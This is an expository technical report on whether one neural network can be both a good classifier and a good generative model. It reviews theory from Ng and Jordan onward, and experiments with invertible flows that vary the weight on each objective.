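# Can one network be both a good classifier and a good generative model, and does it matter for reliability?

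## Classifiers, generative models and networks meant to be both

A classifier assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "tumour" to a tissue slide. A generative model learns what the inputs themselves look like so that it can produce new ones, and many can also score how typical a given input is. Engineers usually build the two separately, but probability theory does not require this. For more than two decades researchers have tried to build one model that does both, lately using a single neural network.

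Much of the interest in networks that both classify and generate comes from a weakness of ordinary classifiers. They can be accurate on data that resembles their training data but badly wrong, with high stated confidence, on data that differs from it. Does a network that has also learned to generate make fewer errors on unfamiliar inputs? When it does make an error, does its typicality score (any number intended to measure how much an input resembles the training data) make the error easier to notice?

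A network could do well on one of these counts and badly on the other. Whether training a network to classify makes it worse at generating, or the reverse, is a separate question, and it concerns performance on familiar data as much as on unfamiliar data.

### The distributions and how they connect

Let x stand for an input and y for its label. A discriminative model is a model of p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. It takes x as given and contains nothing about how likely x was to turn up. A generative model describes how inputs are distributed: either p(x), the distribution of all inputs together, or p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within one class. For continuous inputs the value p(x) is a density rather than a probability, and many papers call it the likelihood of x. The joint distribution p(x,y) covers input and label together, and it factors in two ways:

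p(x,y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

Here p(y) is the prior, the share of each class before anyone looks at the input. Dividing by p(x) gives Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x),

where p(x) is the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all labels. Bayes' rule turns a model of each class's inputs into a classifier. Taking logarithms of the joint distribution gives

log p(x,y) = log p(y|x) + log p(x).

Many hybrids start from this equation. The left side is the quantity a full model of the data should maximize, and the right side splits it into the usual training objectives of a classifier and a density model.

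Research on the practical differences between the approaches predates deep learning. *Generative or Discriminative?* (Bishop and Lasserre, 2007) points out that a joint model can learn from unlabelled inputs because they carry information about p(x), whereas a model of p(y|x) alone cannot use them. However, a generative model has to describe the inputs as well as the labels, and its classification suffers where its assumptions do not match the data. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, which is generative. Logistic regression had the lower error once the training set was large enough, but naive Bayes could reach its own, higher limiting error with far fewer training examples.

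### An example with two bell curves

Suppose x is a single number and there are two equally common classes. Inputs in class 0 follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean −1 and variance 1, and inputs in class 1 follow the same curve with mean +1. The density of class 1 at x, divided by the density of class 0, is exp(−(x−1)²/2) / exp(−(x+1)²/2). This simplifies to exp(2x), so Bayes' rule gives

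p(y=1|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x)).

The density p(x) is the average of the two bell curves. With natural logarithms, three inputs come out as follows.

| Input x | Probability of class 1 | Density p(x) | Log of label probability | Log density | Log joint, for class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.24 | −0.693 | −1.419 | −2.112 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.23 | −0.127 | −1.485 | −1.612 |
| 6 | 99.999% | 0.0000007 | −0.000006 | −14.112 | −14.112 |

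At x = 1 the classifier is fairly confident and the input is ordinary. At x = 6 the classifier is almost certain, but the density is about 300,000 times lower, and only about one in seven million draws from this distribution is 6 or higher. The label probability doesn't reflect how rare the input is because it depends only on how well the two classes fit the input relative to each other. At x = 6 class 1 fits very badly, but class 0 fits far worse.

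A better classifier would not help. A different data set could have inputs spread evenly between −10 and 10 and labels assigned by the same formula. The label probabilities would be identical at every point, but x = 6 would be as ordinary as any other input. Since two data sets can have the same p(y|x) but different outliers, a model of p(y|x) alone cannot determine which inputs are unusual. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Models with Deep and Invertible Features*, gave this as a reason for modelling p(x) too: the density might reveal an outlier before the classifier makes a prediction about it. It is much harder to establish whether the density of an image is as useful for this purpose as the density in this one-dimensional example.

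### Three ways to get both jobs from one network

A standard classifier can also define a density over its inputs. Its last layer produces a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary training does not fix the overall level of the logits. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) use this freedom to treat the sum of the exponentiated logits as an unnormalised density for the input x. This turns the classifier into an energy-based model without adding layers. Such a model has a density proportional to exp(−E(x)), where a network computes the energy E. However, the normalising constant is infeasible to compute in practice, so the model can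 rank inputs by density but cannot give the density itself, and training relies on approximate sampling.

The opposite route is to use a generative classifier, which models p(x|y) for each label and applies Bayes' rule. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, do this for images with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. They add noise to the test image and use the network to predict that noise under each candidate label. They repeat this over several draws of noise and choose the label with the smallest prediction error, a proxy for the highest p(x|y). For text, they put a special label token before the passage and score the whole passage under each label with a language model. Every label needs its own pass through the network, so classification gets slower as the number of classes grows.

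A network can also have a shared body with two outputs. Nalisnick and colleagues pass the input x through an invertible network f, which maps it to a vector of features without losing information. One pass computes both p(y|x) and the density p(x) exactly. A linear classifier on the features gives p(y|x). By the change-of-variables formula, log p(x) equals the log density of the features under a simple distribution, plus the log of a determinant that measures how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.

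A more recent design with a shared body produces both samples and labels. In *Joint Flow Matching* (McAlister and Szymanski, 2026), a network learns to carry an image from noise to data while carrying its label from data to noise. Running the process forwards from a label generates an image, and running it backwards from an image recovers a label. The image output is at the end of the network, and the label output branches off from its narrow middle layer.

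In this report, a "hybrid model" is one network trained on both a classification objective and a generative one, which gives label probabilities as well as a density or samples. A generative classifier trained only to model p(x|y) can also do both jobs, but it is not a hybrid in this sense.

Asking whether one network can do both jobs is only meaningful if the classifier and the generative model share parameters. Minka (2005), in *Discriminative models, not discriminative training*, wrote the joint model as p(y|x) with one set of parameters times p(x) with another, independent set. Fitting the joint model then splits into two separate problems, and the best parameters for p(y|x) are exactly those an ordinary classifier would find. Two separate networks therefore form a valid joint model in which neither affects the other. Merging them can help or harm only through what they share. For instance,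 the detail needed for generation might crowd out the features needed for classification.

### What counts as doing each job well

The obvious measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly. Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence matches how often it is right. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 90% of the predictions made with 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. Grathwohl and colleagues argue that a well-calibrated classifier can be more useful than a more accurate but poorly calibrated one, because its users can tell when to hand a case to a person.

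Average accuracy can hide poor performance on some subgroups, so researchers also measure worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. The Waterbirds benchmark, for example, consists of pictures of land birds and water birds on land or water backgrounds, and in the training set the background usually matches the bird. With standard training, Li and colleagues obtained a classifier that was 88.8% accurate on data like its training data but only 32.2% accurate on its worst group.

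The standard measure for a density is bits per dimension, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of p(x), divided by the number of coordinates in x and averaged over test data. Lower values are better on data like the training data. In *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) explain that if one adds uniform noise of the right width to whole-number pixel values before scoring them, the result is an upper bound on the bits per coordinate that lossless compression based on the model would need. Raw pixel values take 8 bits each, and good models of small photographs get below 3.

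The usual measure of sample quality is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It compares the mean and covariance of the features that a pretrained classifier computes for real and generated images, and a lower score means a closer match. FID needs only samples, so it also works for models whose density has no known normalising constant.

A model can produce good samples without assigning good densities, or the reverse, and Theis and colleagues give simple examples of both. A lookup table of training images produces convincing pictures but assigns a very poor density to images it has not stored. Conversely, mixing a good density model with pure noise, 1% model to 99% noise, makes about 99% of the samples worthless but lowers the density of a real image by at most a factor of 100. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates, that is a loss of about 0.002 bits per dimension,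 less than the rounding in most published results. The mixture also classifies about as well as the original model, because the good component assigns real images a much higher density than the noise does, so poor samples are weak evidence that a model is a poor classifier.

Trained models show the same separation. *Breaking the Likelihood-Quality Trade-off in Diffusion Models by Merging Pretrained Experts* (Esfandiari, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) evaluated two diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. EDM, designed for image quality, had an FID of 2.02 and needed 3.21 bits per dimension. VDM, designed for likelihood, had an FID of 9.37 and needed 2.64 bits. Using EDM for the noisier steps of generation and VDM for the last, almost noiseless ones gave an FID of 2.01 and 2.63 bits per dimension. The trade-off can therefore be avoided, although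 this method used two networks to do it.

McAlister and Szymanski's shared network reached 90.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with an expected calibration error of 0.058 and an FID of 33.55, all measured on familiar data. They attribute the weak FID to the compromise of using one model for two tasks, but confirming this would require a comparison with a matched generator that has no label output.

The usual measure of how well a typicality score detects unfamiliar data is AUROC, the chance that the score is higher for a random in-distribution input than for a random out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one from a source other than the training distribution. A value of 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing. Suppose all the OOD inputs in the bell-curve example sit at x = 6. AUROC is then almost exactly 1 if the score is the density, but almost exactly 0 if it is the classifier's confidence, because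 the classifier is more confident at x = 6 than on nearly every in-distribution input.

### New categories, changed appearance and changed mixtures

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The right response depends on what has changed.

A classifier trained only on cats and dogs may be shown a picture of a bicycle. This is an example of semantic shift, which *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) defines as a test set whose labels do not overlap with the training labels. Every label the classifier can give is then wrong, so the best it can do is abstain or raise an alarm.

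Under covariate shift, the categories stay the same but their appearance changes. Formally, p(x) changes while p(y|x) does not. Camelyon17, from the *WILDS* collection of benchmarks (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), is a realistic example, at least approximately. Its training slides come from some hospitals and its test slides from another, which stains and collects tissue differently. The categories are the same, so the model should label the new slides correctly, and an alarm that would be welcome for a new category may be a nuisance. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that leading detectors relied too heavily on changes in appearance and could easily mistake familiar categories in a new style for OOD inputs.

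The mixture of subgroups can also change while the subgroups stay the same. Koh and colleagues treat the data as a weighted mixture of domains, such as regions or demographic groups, and define subpopulation shift as a change in the weights with no new domains at test time. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond hair from other hair, and very few of the blond people are men. A classifier can do well on average by using gender as a cue but fail on blond men. A photograph of a blond man need not look unusual, so a typicality score may not help much, and worst-group accuracy is the more informative measure.

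Real applications often combine these changes. FMoW, a benchmark of satellite images labelled by land use, tests models on images from later years than their training images and compares their accuracy across regions of the world. Koh and colleagues tested a model that was 55.3% accurate on images from the Americas and 32.8% on images from Africa.

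## Theory: what the two objectives ask of one representation

A network's layers turn an input into a vector of features, called its representation. In a hybrid model, both the label probabilities and the density depend on this vector. The classification and generative objectives reward keeping different information in the vector, which is why some suspect that one network cannot do both well.

Each input in the bell-curve example could have a second coordinate with the same distribution in both classes, which could represent the colour of the wall behind a cat. The ratio of the two class densities doesn't depend on this coordinate, so a classifier can ignore it without losing accuracy. A density model still has to account for it, because log p(x) now includes a term for it. Photographs contain many such details. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues make this contrast in *Understanding the Limitations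 of Conditional Generative Models* (2019), where they explain that a conditional generative model, unlike a classifier, cannot discard anything in the input, even if it is irrelevant to the class.

However, a classifier can discard details but doesn't have to. The invertible network of Nalisnick and colleagues loses no information, and a linear function of its features still gives the label. Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST's handwritten digits with grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The same pixels still determined the label, but the density became much harder to model. With extra weight on classification, their model needed 1.10 bits per dimension on the plain digits and 4.58 on the new images, or roughly 3,600 more bits per image. Accuracy fell only from 99% to 98%. A representation can therefore carry a lot of irrelevant detail and still support a good classifier,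 at least when the classes are as easy to tell apart as digits.

### How little the label weighs

The stronger argument for conflict is that the label contributes very little to the joint likelihood. This can be measured in bits, because a likelihood is also a code length. Encoding one of ten labels takes at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so at 3.5 bits per dimension it takes about 10,750 bits. A model that ignores the image when predicting the label, and gives each class a probability of one in ten, therefore loses at most 3.3 bits out of more than 10,000, or about 0.001 bits per dimension.

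A model that predicts the wrong label can lose more than that. If it gives the true label a probability of one in a million, it loses about 20 bits. A half-trained model therefore risks a smaller loss in likelihood by spreading probability across the labels than by putting nearly all of it on one.

Fetaya and colleagues use this argument to explain why, in earlier work, density models given the label as an extra input had likelihoods no better, and sometimes slightly worse, than models without it. The argument also fits their own results on CIFAR-10. Their class-conditional model was 56.8% accurate when trained on likelihood alone. Giving the label more weight in training raised accuracy to 83.2% but worsened the likelihood by 0.07 bits per dimension, or about 215 bits per image, which is far more than the information in a label.

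The same arithmetic makes a generative classifier sensitive to small errors in density. With ten equally common classes, Bayes' rule gives the correct class a probability of 99.999% when the image's density under that class is about 900,000 times its density under each of the others. That ratio is about 20 bits, or 0.2% of the image's code length. An error of that size in one class's density alone can change the predicted class. Errors that affect all classes equally cancel out, so a poor density model can still be a good classifier.

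The bit count shows only that likelihood provides very little pressure to get the label right for its own sake. This is a weaker claim than Fetaya and colleagues' conclusion that likelihood-based density modelling and robust classification "may fundamentally be at odds". A gain of 3.3 bits is small, but a model that achieves it without losing bits elsewhere has a higher likelihood. The features that identify a cat may also help to predict the pixels. Capturing an animal's outline, pose and fur texture could easily improve a density model's log-likelihood by hundreds of bits, and a model that captures them might need to learn little more to predict the label.

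### When the best density model is also the best classifier

There is a simple case in which the two objectives cannot conflict. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the true distribution to a model is the average number of extra bits one pays for coding data with the model instead of the truth. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a joint distribution it splits in the same way as the log-likelihood:

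KL for (x,y) = KL for x + average KL for y given x

With unlimited data, maximizing the joint likelihood minimizes the left side. If some setting of the parameters gives exactly the true joint distribution, the minimum is zero, so both terms on the right must be zero. The model then has the true p(y|x), and no classifier can do better. The same parameters minimize each term, so changing the relative weight of the two objectives does not change the optimum as long as both weights are positive.

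This guarantee is useful only when the density model is very accurate. The label term cannot exceed the total divergence, so a model with a total divergence of 0.1 bits must be a good classifier. But a model within 0.01 bits per dimension of the true distribution of CIFAR-10, which would be excellent by the usual standards, could still have a total divergence of 31 bits. That is large enough to allow label predictions no better than chance.

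If the two objectives conflict, at least one of the conditions must have failed. The model family may not contain the true distribution, which statisticians call misspecification. The network may be too small, there may be too little data, or training may stop before reaching the best parameters.

A small example shows how misspecification can harm a generative classifier. Suppose two classes are equally common. Inputs in class 0 all lie close to −1, while half of those in class 1 lie close to +1 and the other half close to +9. A generative model that fits one bell curve to each class, with a shared variance, centres the curves at −1 and +5. The boundary between them falls at +2, so the model assigns the inputs near +1 to the wrong class. It gets a quarter of all inputs wrong, and more data will not help. Logistic regression puts its boundary between −1 and +1 and makes almost no errors.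 The generative model makes these errors because moving the curves to correct them would describe the inputs less well. Using two bell curves for class 1 fixes the problem. According to *Contextual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Tabular Data* (2025), a more general asymptotic analysis by Liang and Jordan (2008) showed that a wrong model of the inputs can harm a generative estimator while a discriminative one stays robust.

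### Naive Bayes and logistic regression

Ng and Jordan studied the combined effect of misspecification and limited data by fitting one family of models in two ways. Naive Bayes assumes that an input's features are independent within each class. With two classes and binary features, this makes its log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the class probabilities) a linear function of the features. Logistic regression fits a function of the same form directly.

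Half of their result is easy to prove. With unlimited data, the discriminative method converges to the linear classifier with the fewest errors. Naive Bayes also converges to a linear classifier, so it cannot do better.

The other half is about how quickly each model approaches its limiting error as the number of examples grows. Let n be the number of features. Logistic regression fits its weights jointly. By standard learning theory, a number of examples proportional to n is enough to bring it close to its limiting error, and in the worst case it needs that many. Naive Bayes only estimates how often each feature occurs in each class, which means about 2n separate frequencies. The chance that a given frequency is off by more than a fixed margin falls exponentially with the number of examples, so a number proportional to log n is enough to make all of them accurate at once. Increasing n from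 a thousand to a million only doubles log n.

Accurate frequencies do not guarantee accurate predictions, because the log-odds are a sum of n terms whose small errors can add up. Ng and Jordan therefore assume that a fixed fraction of the features differ between the classes. The log-odds then tend to grow in proportion to n, which keeps them away from zero despite the accumulated error. They also assume that the log-odds do not vary too widely around their average. Independence of the features within each class guarantees this, but some dependence is tolerable. Finally, they assume that neither class is very rare and that no feature is almost constant within a class.

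They tested the prediction on 15 data sets from a public repository, averaging over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes usually did better with few training examples, and logistic regression overtook it as the number grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on small data sets that may not have had enough examples for it to do so.

The log n rate depends on the independence assumption, which lets naive Bayes estimate every parameter separately, so it does not hold for generative models in general. Ng and Jordan note that a Gaussian model with a full covariance matrix, which allows for correlations between features, needs at least on the order of n examples, because with fewer the estimated matrix has no inverse. Deep density models are much further from estimating each parameter separately, and Ng and Jordan's proof does not cover them.

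### What later work upheld and revised

Xue and Titterington raised the main objection in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"* (2008). They repeated the experiments and found the predicted pattern on all eight data sets with continuous features but on only three of the seven with discrete features. They also ran simulations with known distributions. When the data matched the generative model's assumptions, that model was best at every training-set size they tried. When the data badly violated those assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, especially with more data, and they found no convincing sign that the generative model learned faster at first.

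The simulations used only two features, so they could not test a claim about what happens as n grows. They do show that a crossover does not always occur. It seems to require a generative model that is wrong, but not so wrong that it loses its early advantage. Xue and Titterington conclude that the choice between the approaches depends on how much one trusts the model of p(x,y) compared with the model of p(y|x). That depends on the data, so no general theorem can settle the choice.

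In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2023), Zheng, Wu and colleagues fixed a different weakness. The original proof assumes that logistic regression directly minimizes the number of training errors, which is impractical. They instead used the logistic loss, as people do in practice, and extended the analysis from two classes to any fixed number. The rates of log n and n still hold, but the proof now requires the assumption that a linear classifier comes close to the lowest logistic loss that any classifier could reach. This would be implausible for raw pixels but is more reasonable for the features of a large pretrained network.

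They also tested it on such features, freezing seven pretrained vision models and fitting both classifiers to the features for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. Naive Bayes approached its own limit faster in all 14 comparisons. In eight, it was also the better classifier with little data and the worse one with more. Those eight included all six comparisons in which the vision model had learned from labels or captions. Fast convergence is therefore the more robust half of the original finding, but its usefulness depends on how good the limit is.

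Thiry and Guth take the argument beyond linear classifiers in *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024). For a parametric family and N training examples, they write the expected error of the classifier as

error ≈ b + v / (2N),

where the error is the average KL divergence for the label given the input. The bias b is what remains with unlimited data, and v determines how quickly the rest shrinks. The discriminative fit never has the larger b. If the family contains the true distribution, b is zero for both fits, and the generative fit never has the larger v, because it also learns about its parameters from the inputs. For the discriminative fit, v is then simply the number of parameters.

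Thiry and Guth expect large networks to have little bias, so that v matters most and generative training does better. I think this conclusion is premature. They warn that the terms the formula leaves out could grow exponentially with the dimension of the input. The formula also assumes many more examples than parameters. For a network with ten million parameters trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, it would give a discriminative error of 100 in natural-log units, whereas giving all ten classes equal probability produces an error of at most 2.3. Modern classifiers have nowhere near that much error. The formula explains why generative training could help a flexible model, but we can't use it to predict whether it will.

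### A weighted sum, or two models with a coupled prior

Hybrids with a shared network rarely maximize the unweighted joint likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues maximize log p(y|x) + λ log p(x), because the input x has many more dimensions than the label y, and they found that the weight λ improved performance. In their reweighted training, Fetaya and colleagues divide the image term by the number of coordinates. This reduces the contribution of a CIFAR-10 image from 10,750 bits to 3.5 bits, about as much as the label contributes.

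In *Principled Hybrids of Generative and Discriminative Models*, Lasserre, Bishop and Minka (2006) looked for an alternative to such blends, which Bishop and Lasserre describe as heuristic. The problem is that a weighted sum is not the log-likelihood of any one model. Undoing the logarithm gives p(y|x) p(x)^λ. A probability distribution must add up to one over all inputs and labels, and this expression generally does so only if λ is 1. For instance, if p(x) is a bell curve with standard deviation s, the total is proportional to s^(1−λ). A real likelihood would have to divide by this total, which changes as training adjusts s.

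Their alternative starts from Minka's joint model, which has separate parameters of the same form for p(y|x) and p(x), and adds a joint prior over the two sets. If the prior forces the sets to be equal, the result is the ordinary generative model. If it makes them independent, fitting p(x) does not affect the classifier, as with two separate networks. Between these extremes, the prior favours parameter sets that are close together, for example with a Gaussian on their difference. Unlabelled inputs can then influence the classifier's parameters through the prior without fixing them. With few labelled examples, Lasserre and colleagues got the best results at an intermediate setting.

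If the model family contains the true distribution and data are unlimited, every positive λ leads to the same optimum, whether or not the objective is a likelihood. The distinction matters when the model of the inputs is wrong. With a fixed λ, the misfit in p(x) continues to distort the classifier however much data there is. A fixed prior has less relative influence as data accumulate, so the classifier eventually approaches the result of purely discriminative training.

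The proposal's drawback for a single network is that it needs two complete sets of parameters, except at the fully generative extreme. In deep learning, this means two networks of the same shape and a penalty on the distance between them. The proposal avoids the conflict partly by giving up full parameter sharing. Most later hybrids kept the weighted sum.

### The argument that a classifier needs a bad generator

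*Good Semi-supervised Learning that Requires a Bad GAN* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2017) makes what sounds like the strongest claim that the two objectives conflict. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces samples and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real data. In the semi-supervised version, where only some of the real images have labels, the discriminator is also the classifier. It has one output for each of the K real classes and an extra one for generated images. It is trained to put labelled images in the right class, unlabelled images in any of the K real classes, and generated images in the extra class.

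If the generator is perfect, unlabelled and generated images have the same distribution, and the optimal discriminator gives the extra class a probability of one half everywhere. A flexible enough classifier trained only on the labelled images can achieve this by adding the same amount to all K real logits, which changes the probability of the extra class but not the relative probabilities of the real classes. The unlabelled images therefore don't constrain the boundaries between the real classes and may bring no benefit.

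If the generator is bad in that its samples fall in the gaps between classes, the discriminator has to give the real classes high scores on real images and low scores in the gaps, so the boundary between cats and dogs can't run through the cats. Dai and colleagues prove that the classifier will label the unlabelled images correctly if the generated samples separate the classes in feature space and training succeeds on the labelled, unlabelled and generated images.

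The argument is sound but narrower than the title suggests. The generator and the classifier are separate networks, and the generator only supplies training examples, so the result doesn't show whether one representation can support both jobs. The result is also about a generator of p(x) in one particular training scheme. A perfect model of p(x|y) for each class would give a perfect classifier by Bayes' rule, without a discriminator.

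The scheme still benefits from knowledge of the input distribution, because placing samples away from the data requires knowing where the data are. Dai and colleagues used a separate density model to steer the generator away from high-density regions. This works only if low-density gaps exist and the density model can detect them, which is doubtful for natural images. When Fetaya and colleagues blended pairs of CIFAR-10 images from different classes, their model gave the blends a slightly higher likelihood, on average, than the real images.

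### Which causes of conflict apply to modern networks

Modern density models are far from the case in which conflict is impossible. Of the two CIFAR-10 diffusion models that Esfandiari and colleagues compared, the one designed for image quality needed 0.57 bits per dimension more than the other. If these figures are comparable code lengths, its density is at least 1,750 bits per image away from the truth, although its pictures are excellent. We cannot tell from this number alone whether the model family, network size or training objective is responsible, but for this model the objective is a likely cause. The architecture can also be a problem. Thiry and Guth note that image classifiers usually reduce an image to a short list of logits, while denoisers have a second half that builds an image of the original size, and a single network has to reconcile the two designs.

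*Generative or Discriminative? Revisiting Text Classification in the Era of Transformers* (Kasa, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence about capacity. It compares text classifiers trained from scratch on nine data sets, using transformers (the standard architecture for language models) with 1, 6 and 12 layers. With one layer, only the discriminative model kept improving as the data grew, and the generative models never had an advantage. With 12 layers, an autoregressive and a diffusion-based generative model both beat the discriminative model when labelled data were scarce, but their lead shrank as the data grew. With plentiful data, the best 12-layer model learned to fill in masked words and treated the label as another masked word.

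The classical pattern therefore depended on network size as well as the amount of data. Kasa and colleagues suggest that a large network has enough capacity for both tasks, while a small one has to trade them off. Their results are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others, because they compared different kinds of model and did not vary the weight on the two objectives within one hybrid.

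At least one important family of hybrids, energy-based classifiers, can be difficult to optimize. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues trained these classifiers with different mixtures of the two objectives in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026). The gradients of the two terms could differ by orders of magnitude, which destabilized training until the researchers rescaled one to match the other. A poor result from such a hybrid may therefore reflect a badly chosen weight or unstable training, and does not prove that the representation cannot serve both purposes.

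Unlike the other factors, limited data can make the two objectives help each other. Thiry and Guth point out that classifiers can fit their training set perfectly even when the labels are random, so a low training loss doesn't guarantee good features. The inputs contain far more information than the labels, and a network that must also model the inputs has less freedom to fit the labels in arbitrary ways. Li and colleagues analyse, for Gaussian features, whether this also makes the network less dependent on misleading cues after a distribution shift. The results of Ng and Jordan and their successors all assume that the training and test data come from the same distribution.

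Based on this evidence, I expect a trade-off in small networks and in hybrids with badly balanced objectives, and I expect it to shrink as networks grow. We can't predict from theory how large it will be in a particular network or, when labels are scarce, whether combining the objectives will help or hurt.

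## Controlled experiments that vary the weight between the objectives

It is hard to measure a trade-off between classification and generation by comparing published models, because models with different objectives usually also differ in architecture, size and training data. In 2021, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming found that an unsupervised generative network was better than a supervised classifier at predicting how glossy people judge a surface to be. Chang Ortega and colleagues repeated the comparison using one architecture for both objectives, and the classifier did better. They attribute the earlier result to the difference in architecture.

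A controlled experiment keeps the network and data the same and changes only the weight on each objective. If accuracy or density then changes systematically, the cause is either the weight itself or how well the training procedure works at that weight. A learning rate or number of epochs that suits one weight may not suit another, so a poor result can reflect unfinished training.

### An invertible network with an adjustable weight

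The invertible network of Nalisnick and colleagues is a normalizing flow, so its features are meant to follow a simple distribution, here a standard bell curve for each coordinate. Its main component is the coupling layer, which splits its input into two halves and copies the first. It then scales and shifts the numbers in the second half by amounts that a small network computes from the first half. Since the first half is still available, one can recompute those amounts and undo the operation. Other layers mix the coordinates so that all of them eventually change.

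In symbols, the change-of-variables formula is

log p(x) = log p(f(x)) + log |det J|,

where f is the network and J is the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain why the formula needs the determinant. A small region around x must contain the same probability before and after the transformation, so if f expands the region, the density at x is higher than the density at f(x) by the same factor. For example, suppose x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 and f multiplies it by 10. The feature then has a standard deviation of 1, and the density of x is ten times that of the feature. In a coupling layer, the log of the determinant is just the sum of the logs of the scaling factors, which is cheap to compute.

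The objectives could conflict through the determinant in this formula. Maximizing it favours features that change a lot when the input changes slightly, whereas many classifier training methods penalize that sensitivity. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore interpret a lower weight on log p(x) as a form of regularization.

They set this weight, λ, to multiples of 1/D, where D is the number of coordinates in an image. At λ = 1/D, the log density per coordinate counts as much as the log probability of the label. The table shows their results on MNIST and SVHN, a set of colour photographs of house-number digits. Label log-loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

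| Data | Weight λ | Error | Label log-loss | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 0.67% | 0.082 | 81.80 |
| MNIST | 0.01/D | 0.73% | 0.035 | 1.83 |
| MNIST | 1/D | 2.22% | 0.081 | 1.26 |
| MNIST | 10/D | 4.01% | 0.145 | 1.25 |
| SVHN | 0 | 4.26% | 0.225 | 15.40 |
| SVHN | 0.1/D | 4.86% | 0.260 | 3.35 |
| SVHN | 1/D | 5.23% | 0.253 | 2.40 |
| SVHN | 10/D | 7.27% | 0.268 | 2.23 |

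The densities at λ = 0 are very poor because training did not push the features to follow the bell curves. Even a small weight fixes most of this. On SVHN, raising λ from 0.1/D to 1/D lowered the code length by 0.95 bits per dimension, or about 2,900 bits per image, and raised the error by 0.37 percentage points. The next tenfold increase lowered the code length by only about 520 bits per image and raised the error by 2.04 points. On MNIST, the last increase barely improved the densities and nearly doubled the error.

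Lower accuracy did not always mean higher log-loss. On MNIST, the hybrid with the smallest density weight made slightly more errors than the pure classifier but had less than half its log-loss, probably because it was less confident when it was wrong. On SVHN, however, every hybrid had a higher log-loss than the pure classifier.

### Giving the density its full weight

The highest weight in this sweep, 10/D, is only about 0.003 for an SVHN image, which has 3,072 coordinates. This is far below the weight of 1 that gives the ordinary joint likelihood. Chen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Flows for Invertible Generative Modeling*, included that weight, training flows at λ = 0, 1/D and 1. They also varied the type of invertible block while keeping the rest of the experiment similar. They used coupling blocks, with and without learned mixing of channels, and residual blocks, which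 compute x + g(x). A residual block is invertible if g always shrinks the distance between two inputs.

Perugachi-Diaz, Tomczak and Bhulai (2021), in *Invertible DenseNets with Concatenated LipSwish*, repeated the sweep with dense blocks, a variant in which each layer inside g passes on its input along with its output. Both groups fed the classifier features from several depths of the network, whereas Nalisnick and colleagues used only the final features. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

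| Type of block | Accuracy, λ = 0 | Accuracy, λ = 1/D | Bits per dim., λ = 1/D | Accuracy, λ = 1 | Bits per dim., λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | 89.77% | 87.58% | 4.30 | 67.62% | 3.54 |
| Coupling with channel mixing | 90.82% | 87.96% | 4.09 | 67.38% | 3.47 |
| Residual | 91.78% | 90.47% | 3.62 | 70.32% | 3.39 |
| Dense | 92.40% | 90.79% | 3.49 | 75.67% | 3.31 |

Adding the density at a weight of 1/D lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, and raising the weight to 1 lowered it by another 15 to 21 points. The drop was even larger on SVHN, where the residual network's accuracy fell from 95.79% to 58.52%, but on MNIST the same kind of network lost less than a point.

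Accuracy can fall so far because the label term is so small compared with the density term. Between λ = 1/D and λ = 1, the residual network's density improved by about 700 bits per CIFAR-10 image, which far outweighs a loss of a few bits on the label in the joint likelihood.

Because these networks are invertible, their features still contain the information needed to predict the label when accuracy drops. The classifier, which is a single linear layer followed by a softmax in the dense-block version, just can't read the label off as easily. A larger classifier could probably recover much of the accuracy. But a large enough one would be a second network that does the recognition by itself, and the experiment would no longer be a good test of sharing one network between the two objectives.

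The choice of block mattered about as much as the choice of objective. At λ = 1/D, the dense-block hybrid was more accurate than the plain coupling network trained only to classify, and it had a better density than the plain coupling network at λ = 1. Residual and dense blocks beat both kinds of coupling block in every column, and the dense-block network was no larger than the residual one. Chen and colleagues suggest that coupling blocks are too inflexible to do more than one task well at a time. A trade-off measured with coupling blocks is therefore partly due to the choice of block.

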